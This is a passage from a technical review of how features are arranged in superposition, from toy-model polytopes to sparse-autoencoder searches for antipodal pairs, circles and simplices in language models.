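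With fewer than 2m features, a network can avoid positive overlaps in many ways. For example, three features in a plane can be separated by three angles of 120 degrees, or by angles of 100, 130 and 130 degrees. Both triangles reproduce a single active feature exactly. The regular triangle is better only when several features are active, and its error summed over pairs is then only slightly lower, at 0.375 compared with 0.392. Such inputs are rare at high sparsity, so training only weakly favours the regular shape. At 2m features, antipodal pairs are the only arrangement without a positive overlap.

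Training time probably matters because features change their dimensionality in jumps. A run that stops before the last jumps leaves some groups unfinished.

### Crowded dimensions

Sparser features make it worthwhile to store more of them per dimension, and shapes in two or three dimensions soon become crowded. Larger subspaces have more room:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Largest overlap |
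|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon | 2 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Icosahedron | 3 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Regular polygon with 60 corners | 2 | 30 | 0.99 |
| The universally optimal set of 240 points | 8 | 30 | 0.50 |

In a polygon with 60 corners, a bias that silences the neighbours of an active feature also removes nearly all of that feature's signal. Eight dimensions can hold the same number of features per dimension with neighbours 60 degrees apart, as in a hexagon. This fits Jermyn's argument that very sparse features should occupy fewer and larger subspaces, and the sweep by Ivanov and colleagues, where features in the sparsest models were spread over several eigenspaces.

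### Models that have to store every feature

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, studies much more crowded models. The team trained toy models with 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions, and larger ones with 10,240 features in 8 to 1,024 dimensions. Each input had one active feature on average, and some features were active more often than others.

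In one set of experiments, weight decay was used to control superposition. Positive weight decay shrinks all the feature vectors at every training step, while negative weight decay pulls the length of each vector towards 1. With a weight decay of 0.1, the large models stored only about one feature per dimension, so ordinary weight decay can remove the small shapes by removing most of the superposition. With a weight decay of −1, the models stored every feature, up to 1,280 per dimension.

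In those crowded models, the roughly m²/2 frequent features with long vectors had an average squared overlap of about 1/m. That average is weak evidence about their arrangement, because every tight frame of the same size reaches the same minimum and random vectors come close to it.

The variance of the absolute overlaps is a better test. It is zero for an ETF and about 0.36/m for random vectors. In most of the trained models it was much smaller than the random value, especially when the features had similar frequencies, so the frequent features were closer to an ETF than to random vectors. When frequencies fell steeply, the variance could exceed the random value. The team suggests that the space a feature gets then shrinks gradually with its frequency, without a sharp division into two groups.

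The arrangement affects how the loss falls as the model widens:

- **One feature per dimension.** The loss is about 4/3 times the total frequency of the missing features. It follows a power law in m only if the frequencies follow one.
- **Every feature stored.** The loss falls roughly as 1/m, like the squared overlaps. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three different frequency distributions.
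- **Every feature stored, with steep frequencies.** If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^α and α exceeds about 1.5, the loss falls faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)). The team explains this by the rare features beyond the first m²/2, whose total frequency shrinks at that rate.

These results describe models that a training term forces to store everything. They don't show that reconstruction error alone would produce the same arrangement.

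### The same measurements in language models

The team then treated the tokens of language models (words and pieces of words) as features. It used the rows of the language-model head, the matrix that turns the last hidden vector into a score for each token, as the feature vectors. The models came from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families and had about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a vector of non-zero length, so the models store far more tokens than they have dimensions. The average squared cosine between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, but the data were too noisy to fit a line.

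The team also fitted the models' losses on four text collections to C/m^a plus a constant for each combination of model family and collection. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. A similar estimate from published results on the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both exponents are close to the 1 that the toy model predicts, but wider language models are also deeper. Shi and colleagues accept that depth accounts for part of the loss, and conclude that the fits support an empirical connection whose mechanism is not yet established. The 1/m trend in the overlaps doesn't show which arrangement is present either, for the reason given above. The number of tokens is stronger evidence against small shapes. If 50,000 tokens shared 1,000 dimensions as polygons in separate planes, each polygon would have 100 corners, only 3.6 degrees apart.

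### Overlaps that resemble noise

Features that are all alike can also lose their small shapes when the model is large. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained models with up to 8,192 independent, equally frequent features over a wide range of densities and widths. They used one matrix, W_in, to store features and another, W_out, to read them, so the product W = W_out W_in replaces the Gram matrix.

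In large models, the diagonal entries of W were nearly equal, and so were the biases. In one model with 512 features and an activation density of 4.5 per cent, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases −0.18 ± 0.01. The off-diagonal entries were small and looked like noise with mean zero.

To check whether a few large overlaps dominate any feature's interference, the team calculated

Λ = max_i Σ_{j≠i} |W_ij|³ / (Σ_{j≠i} W_ij²)^(3/2)

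Λ is 1 for antipodal pairs, 0.71 for triangles and 0.61 for pentagons, however many of them the model contains. It approaches zero only if every feature overlaps slightly with many others. In the trained models, Λ fell towards zero as n grew, at every density and width. Among the smallest models, only those trained on dense data had nearly even overlaps. The small models trained on sparse data could therefore contain small groups of features with large overlaps, but the largest models could not.

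When many small overlaps add up, the interference is approximately Gaussian, and only its mean and variance matter. A bias can absorb the mean. For activation density p, the team proved that the variance, measured relative to the diagonal entries, satisfies

σ² ≥ ((4p − 3p²)/12) · (n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature, and the second is the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps. Equality requires W to be symmetric, with equal non-zero eigenvalues. The best W is then the Gram matrix of a tight frame of vectors of equal length, so separate matrices for storing and reading give no advantage here.

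The team tested this theory with artificial weights, building W from m randomly chosen rows of a Hadamard matrix and tuning only its scale and a common bias. These weights have a fractal pattern that resembles a Persian rug and don't look like trained weights, yet their loss matched that of the trained models. The loss depends on the total interference, not on which features overlap.

The trained models do as well as the best arrangement with evenly spread interference, but other arrangements can do better. With two features per dimension and p = 0.05, the lowest possible variance is 0.016, which gives an expected loss of roughly 0.002 per feature. Antipodal pairs have a loss of p²/6, or about 0.0004, in a model of any size. If large models spread such features evenly, training has failed to find a much better arrangement. The stopping rule may have contributed, because training ended as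 soon as the average loss over 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100, which can happen on a plateau between two jumps.

### Dropping features in large models

Guo and colleagues use a similar picture of Gaussian interference to explain when a large model drops features. Storing a feature adds interference, which decreases as the model widens, while the error from dropping it does not depend on the width. With E active features on average, the model starts to store everything at a width of about

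m* ~ E ln(n/E)

up to a constant factor. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the expression gives about 265. Well below m*, the loss summed over all features is about 4E/3, close to the loss from storing nothing. Well above it, the loss is about (2/3)(E²/m) ln(n/E), which again falls as 1/m. It also grows almost with the square of E, whereas in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* it grew roughly in proportion to E. The results need not conflict, since those models had at most about 7.5 active features on average, and the formula assumes many.

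Guo and colleagues associate polytopes with models where both the number of active features and m are small, and evenly spread interference with models where both are large. The 2022 experiment doesn't fit neatly into either group. At a density of 0.05, it had 20 active features in 30 dimensions, and its clusters show that small shapes can persist at that size.

### Other activation functions

The preference for antipodal pairs depends on the ReLU removing negative readouts completely. Suppose one feature is active with value 1, all vectors have length 1 and the biases are zero. The table shows the output for each inactive feature with three activation functions, including GeLU, a smoothed ReLU common in language models.

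| Shape | ReLU | GeLU | Squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair (one inactive feature) | 0 | −0.16 | 1 |
| Triangle (two inactive features) | 0 | −0.15 | 0.25 |

With a squaring activation, the two features of an antipodal pair always have the same output, so the network cannot show which one is active. GeLU leaves a small error even when only one feature is active.

Scherlis and colleagues used these three functions when they compared their model with that of Elhage and colleagues. Some aspects of the phase diagram seem to depend on the activation function, the model or both. Their own model gave the same general picture with all three functions. At mild sparsity, the feature whose importance they varied jumped from no dimension to a whole one, and at high sparsity its share of a dimension changed gradually.

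The number of dimensions also affected sharing in the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues. With six features in three dimensions, a feature shared its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but this did not happen in five dimensions. Kshitij Sachan concluded from the replication of the 2022 phase diagrams that some activation functions lead to more sharing than others. These comparisons show that the phase boundaries move, but they cover too few features to show which shapes replace pentagons or antiprisms.

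The activation function should matter less in large models with evenly spread interference. Cowsik and colleagues proved that no function that acts on each output separately, or selects which outputs to keep, can change how the loss scales at high sparsity, apart from logarithmic factors.

### A ReLU on the hidden layer

In all the models so far, the hidden coordinates have no special role, so rotating the hidden space changes nothing. Many layers in real networks apply an activation function to each hidden coordinate, or neuron. Elhage and colleagues studied this case with the model

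h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With a ReLU on the hidden layer, rotating the feature vectors changes the output because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The Gram matrix therefore no longer determines what the network does. For example, an antipodal pair on a single neuron fails because, with W = [1, −1], the hidden value ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero whenever the second feature is active alone.

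The team trained this model with ten features and five neurons, each feature having 0.75 times the importance of the one before it. When the data was dense, many neurons each represented a single feature. As sparsity increased, more neurons represented several features, and some models contained both kinds. Features that shared neurons still followed the axes, since each typically corresponded to a particular set of neurons. The best solution also kept the same weight configuration across ranges of sparsity.

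A hand-built code shows how sets of neurons can store more features than there are neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each of ten features can have its own pair, with weight 1/√2 on those two neurons and −1/√2 on the other three. When a single feature is active with value 1, only its pair of neurons turns on, and its readout is 1. Features that share one of these neurons have readout 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and features that share neither have readout −1, which the output ReLU removes. The code stores two features per dimension, as antipodal pairs do, but its vectors cannot rotate freely.

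Marius Hobbhahn replicated these experiments and found the same results. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden ReLU does not help the model reconstruct its input. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, and the neurons then behave linearly. Without biases, a model with enough features can imitate biases by averaging over many features. The team therefore also trained a network to compute absolute values, which requires the hidden ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Features aligned with neurons in that network too.

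### The conditions compared

Correlated and unequal features can also deform or replace the small shapes, so the table includes them.

| Condition | Expected arrangement | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions, many competing features, long training | Clean small shapes | Good for the shapes, which several groups replicated; weak for the effects of competition and training time |
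| Very sparse features, fewer than 2m of them | Irregular groups without positive overlaps | A calculation, consistent with the informal note |
| Positive weight decay | About one feature per dimension | Good in toy models with unequal frequencies |
| Many features per dimension, lengths held near 1 | Frequent features close to an ETF, rare ones crowded | Good in toy models; indirect in language models |
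| Many features and many dimensions | Evenly spread interference, with no small groups | Good for what training produces; weaker for what is optimal |
| GeLU or squaring instead of ReLU | Different phase boundaries; one large block in the quadratic model | Good for the quadratic model; limited to six features for the comparison |
| ReLU on the hidden layer | Features aligned with neurons or sets of neurons | Moderate: replicated, but in very small models |
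| Correlated features | Merged pairs, clusters or circles | Good in toy models, including some trained on text |
| Unequal importance or frequency | Deformed shapes and jumps between them | Good for a few features; open for thousands |

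## Looking for the shapes in language models

In the toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and can read their arrangement from the weight matrix W. A language model's features aren't known in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations, and their methods can introduce a false shape or hide a real one.

### What would count as a polytope

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the language model's activations. It turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its latent. In most SAEs, latents cannot be negative. Researchers treat the learned directions as candidate feature vectors.

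An SAE can score well without finding the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Any shapes among such directions would mostly reflect those random values.

A convincing polytope would therefore have to meet several conditions:

- Evidence other than the SAE's directions, such as the effect of changing a feature on the model's output, supports the choice of features.
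- The inner products within the group match the shape in sign as well as size, and those with features outside the group are close to zero.
- Random vectors or randomly chosen groups rarely show the same pattern.
- The features are unrelated, so they could swap corners without making the model worse.

The last condition distinguishes features that share dimensions only to save space from features that share them because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues call the interference incidental in the first case and structural in the second. If a model placed "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" at opposite ends of a line, the interference would be incidental. The interference in the toy model's polytopes of independent features is all incidental.

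### Antipodal pairs

An antipodal pair is the easiest shape to look for, because it needs only two opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many in SAEs trained on GPT-2 and on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They gave each latent i the score

s_i = max_{j≠i} cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

where e_i is the direction along which the SAE reads latent i and d_i is the direction it uses to rebuild the activation. Exact opposites score 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but the team found none.)

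Each of these pairs seems to represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative, so they are probably different from the toy model's pairs, in which two separate, rarely active features share a line. For example, the combined activation of one pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Since latents cannot be negative, the SAE needs one for each half of the line. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative latents. The line itself comes from the language model. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the frequent latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no frequent latents appeared.

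Latents that were active more often tended to score higher, so the evidence for pairs is weakest among rare latents, where we would expect pairs based on the toy model. The score also gives little evidence about other shapes. If the SAE's encoder and decoder used the same directions, a triangle's corners would score only 0.25 and a tetrahedron's 0.11.

An SAE can also hide a real antipodal pair by learning only one of its two features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested SAEs on a toy model with known features, two of which pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998). One SAE direction matched both almost perfectly, apart from its sign, but its latent was active whenever the first feature was and never for the second. A comparison that ignores signs would count both features as found. Across two SAEs, removing the matched latent had no effect for some features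 that seemed to be recovered, and all of these features came from five such pairs.

### Circles of days and months

The best-known shapes in language models are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Their search had three steps:

1. Group the SAE's directions by cosine similarity.
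2. For each group, rebuild the activations from that group alone.
3. Project the result onto planes and measure how hard it is to split into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together.

Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. Each set lay in order around a circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

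This search was poorly suited to finding the toy model's polytopes. Its first step groups similar directions, but the corners of a triangle or tetrahedron point away from one another. Its last step gives a low rank to features that never occur together, and Engels and colleagues give a simplex with one active corner as an example of a shape that can be split.

They also tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday:

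| Model | Correct on days | Correct on months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day or month to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too but cannot do the task, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

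The days of the week sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them in ordinary use. But Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They moved the activation around the circle at an early layer and measured how sharply a later layer responded. The response was weak near each of the seven days and strong between them, so the later activation changed in steps.

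They then looked for inputs whose activations fall between two days. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

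The days therefore behave more like the seven corners of a polygon than like a continuous circle. The calendar order comes from meaning, probably through the words that occur near each day or month, as in the word-count theory of Karkada and colleagues. Packing does not explain the polygon. Seven unrelated features can go around a heptagon in 360 orders, and 12 around a dodecagon in about 20 million, so chance would rarely put them in calendar order. Neighbouring days are also closer together than vectors that repel one another would be, as the months are in the toy model.

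### Simplices for categories

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported simplices in Gemma. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that records which nouns are kinds of which others.

A language model scores each possible next word y by the inner product of its final hidden vector with a word vector g(y). After a change of coordinates, Park and colleagues look for a vector v for "animal" that has the same inner product, ‖v‖², with every animal word. They make two claims about such vectors:

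- The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish are the corners of a simplex.
- The step from a general concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the general concept. Moving from "animal" to "mammal", for example, should not change how strongly the model represents "animal".

Together these give a polytope built from simplices in perpendicular directions. It resembles a tegum product, but its simplices do not share a centre, because the simplex of animal classes sits at the "animal" corner of a larger simplex.

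The simplices themselves are weak evidence, because any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, though usually an irregular one. In the abstract of the published version, Park and colleagues (2025) refer to polytopes instead of simplices and add results for LLaMA-3.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a forum post, repeated the analysis with five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories also formed a simplex and met the perpendicularity condition. The vectors for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one might expect them to be opposite. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the simplex and perpendicularity results are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions.

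Nonsense can pass because both conditions can be met exactly, whatever the words mean. Suppose the vectors for 100 words are linearly independent, as random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions almost certainly would be. Let v_A be the weighted average of these vectors nearest the origin, where weights can be negative but must add up to 1. The difference between v_A and any other such average is perpendicular to v_A, so v_A·g(y) = ‖v_A‖² for every word y on the list. If we choose v_B in the same way for a shorter list taken from the first, v_B is also one of these averages, so v_B − v_A is perpendicular to v_A. This guarantees the same inner product with v_A only for words used to calculate it, so an animal left off the list may have a different one.

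The sizes of the overlaps are more informative. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), presenting the same work, compared the cosines between concept vectors with distances in the WordNet hierarchy and found that the cosines reflect the relations between concepts. This could be partly because nested categories share words. If word vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the average vector of a 100-word list and that of a 25-word list inside it have a cosine of 0.5, whatever the words mean.

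Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoid this problem by using one vector per word. They found that words closer together in the hierarchy occur near each other more often. In their example of organisms, the fitted measure of co-occurrence falls to about 29 per cent of its previous value with each step apart in the hierarchy. They proved that this pattern makes the main directions of the word vectors separate broad groups first and finer ones later. In the organism example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same order in simple word embeddings and in Gemma 2B.

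So the hierarchy affects the arrangement through word statistics. Packing explains little here, because a few categories fit easily in 2,048 dimensions.

### A direct search for simplices

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for a different kind of simplex. When a small network learns to predict sequences produced by a process with hidden states, its activations can form a simplex with one corner per state. Each point in the simplex represents a probability distribution over the states, with certainty at the corners.

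Levinson grouped 16,384 SAE directions by the subspaces they span and fitted simplices to the activations of each group. Thirteen groups looked promising, eleven with three corners and two with four. Three groups of randomly chosen latents also passed this first screening.

A simplex could appear just because different latents cover different parts of the same region. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than any single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of the test, and none of the random groups passed either.

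Changing the model's activations gave less clear results. Moving them towards a chosen corner worked about as well for the random groups as for most of the real ones. The best real group, which seems to encode grammatical person, scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

Even if it holds up, it would not confirm the toy model's account. Probabilities that add up to 1 form a simplex whether or not dimensions are scarce, so the structure would again come from meaning.

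### Curves and clusters

Representations of quantities can lie on curves. Levinson cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found that the representation of character counts follows a curved manifold, a smooth line or surface in activation space. Neighbouring counts lie next to each other because their meanings are similar.

Packing may help explain the curvature. If the counts lay on a straight line, a linear readout could only rise or fall along it, so it could not peak at 42. On a suitable curve, such as an arc of a circle, a linear readout can peak at any chosen point. A curve can therefore keep many values distinct without giving each its own dimension.

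Related features also form clusters. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that SAE features that are active together lie close together far more often than expected by chance, and form large regions it calls lobes. This fits the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found in their model of text.

### The argument from Apollo Research

The essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes from such findings that the positions of feature vectors need their own explanation. Suppose someone describes an activation space by listing all its features in words and adding that any nearly perpendicular arrangement of their vectors will do. A copy built from this description would have a feature for every day of the week, but the days would no longer be in order. The essay argues that the copy would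 contain less information and that a model could make less use of it.

Maps of SAE features are further evidence that a list of features doesn't explain everything important. If it did, the maps should look random, but they are full of structure. According to the essay, circles are probably just the easiest examples to notice, because they fit in a plane and researchers already knew them from modular arithmetic. The essay does not settle whether the remedy is a collection of separate explanations, an addition to the theory of superposition or a replacement for it.

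The main reply is that co-occurrence accounts for part of this structure. The essay already allows that the explanation might include correlations between features, but it expresses doubt that a huge table of correlations counts as understanding. Karkada and colleagues and Nava and Wyart reduce this doubt by replacing the table with the simple rule that co-occurrence depends on distance in time or in the hierarchy.

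The reply does not cover every case, since Prieto and colleagues obtained circles from modular addition without any correlations in the data. Co-occurrence also cannot show whether a model uses an arrangement. For days and months, the evidence that models do so comes from interventions by Engels and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues cite a case in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but does not calculate with it.

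### Small fractions and perpendicular groups

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have found the toy model's small polytopes in a trained language model, either as clusters of feature dimensionality at 2/3, 2/5 or 3/8, or as small groups of unrelated features in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Prieto and colleagues contrast the circles and clusters found in real models with the regular polytopes of the theory. The crowding that Liu and colleagues measured among token vectors in language models also makes small shapes unlikely.

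This is mostly for lack of suitable searches. The largest searches described here looked for circles and for mixtures of hidden states. The spectral methods of Ivanov and colleagues work on any weight matrix, but they tested the dimensionality rule on toy models.

Measuring dimensionality from an SAE would not settle whether a language model's features form these shapes, because the values depend partly on how many directions the researcher gives the SAE. The dimensionalities cannot add up to more than the model's number of dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so the average is at most about 0.14 for an SAE with 16,384 directions and 0.07 for one with 32,768. This problem would go away only if the SAE had exactly one direction for each of the model's features.
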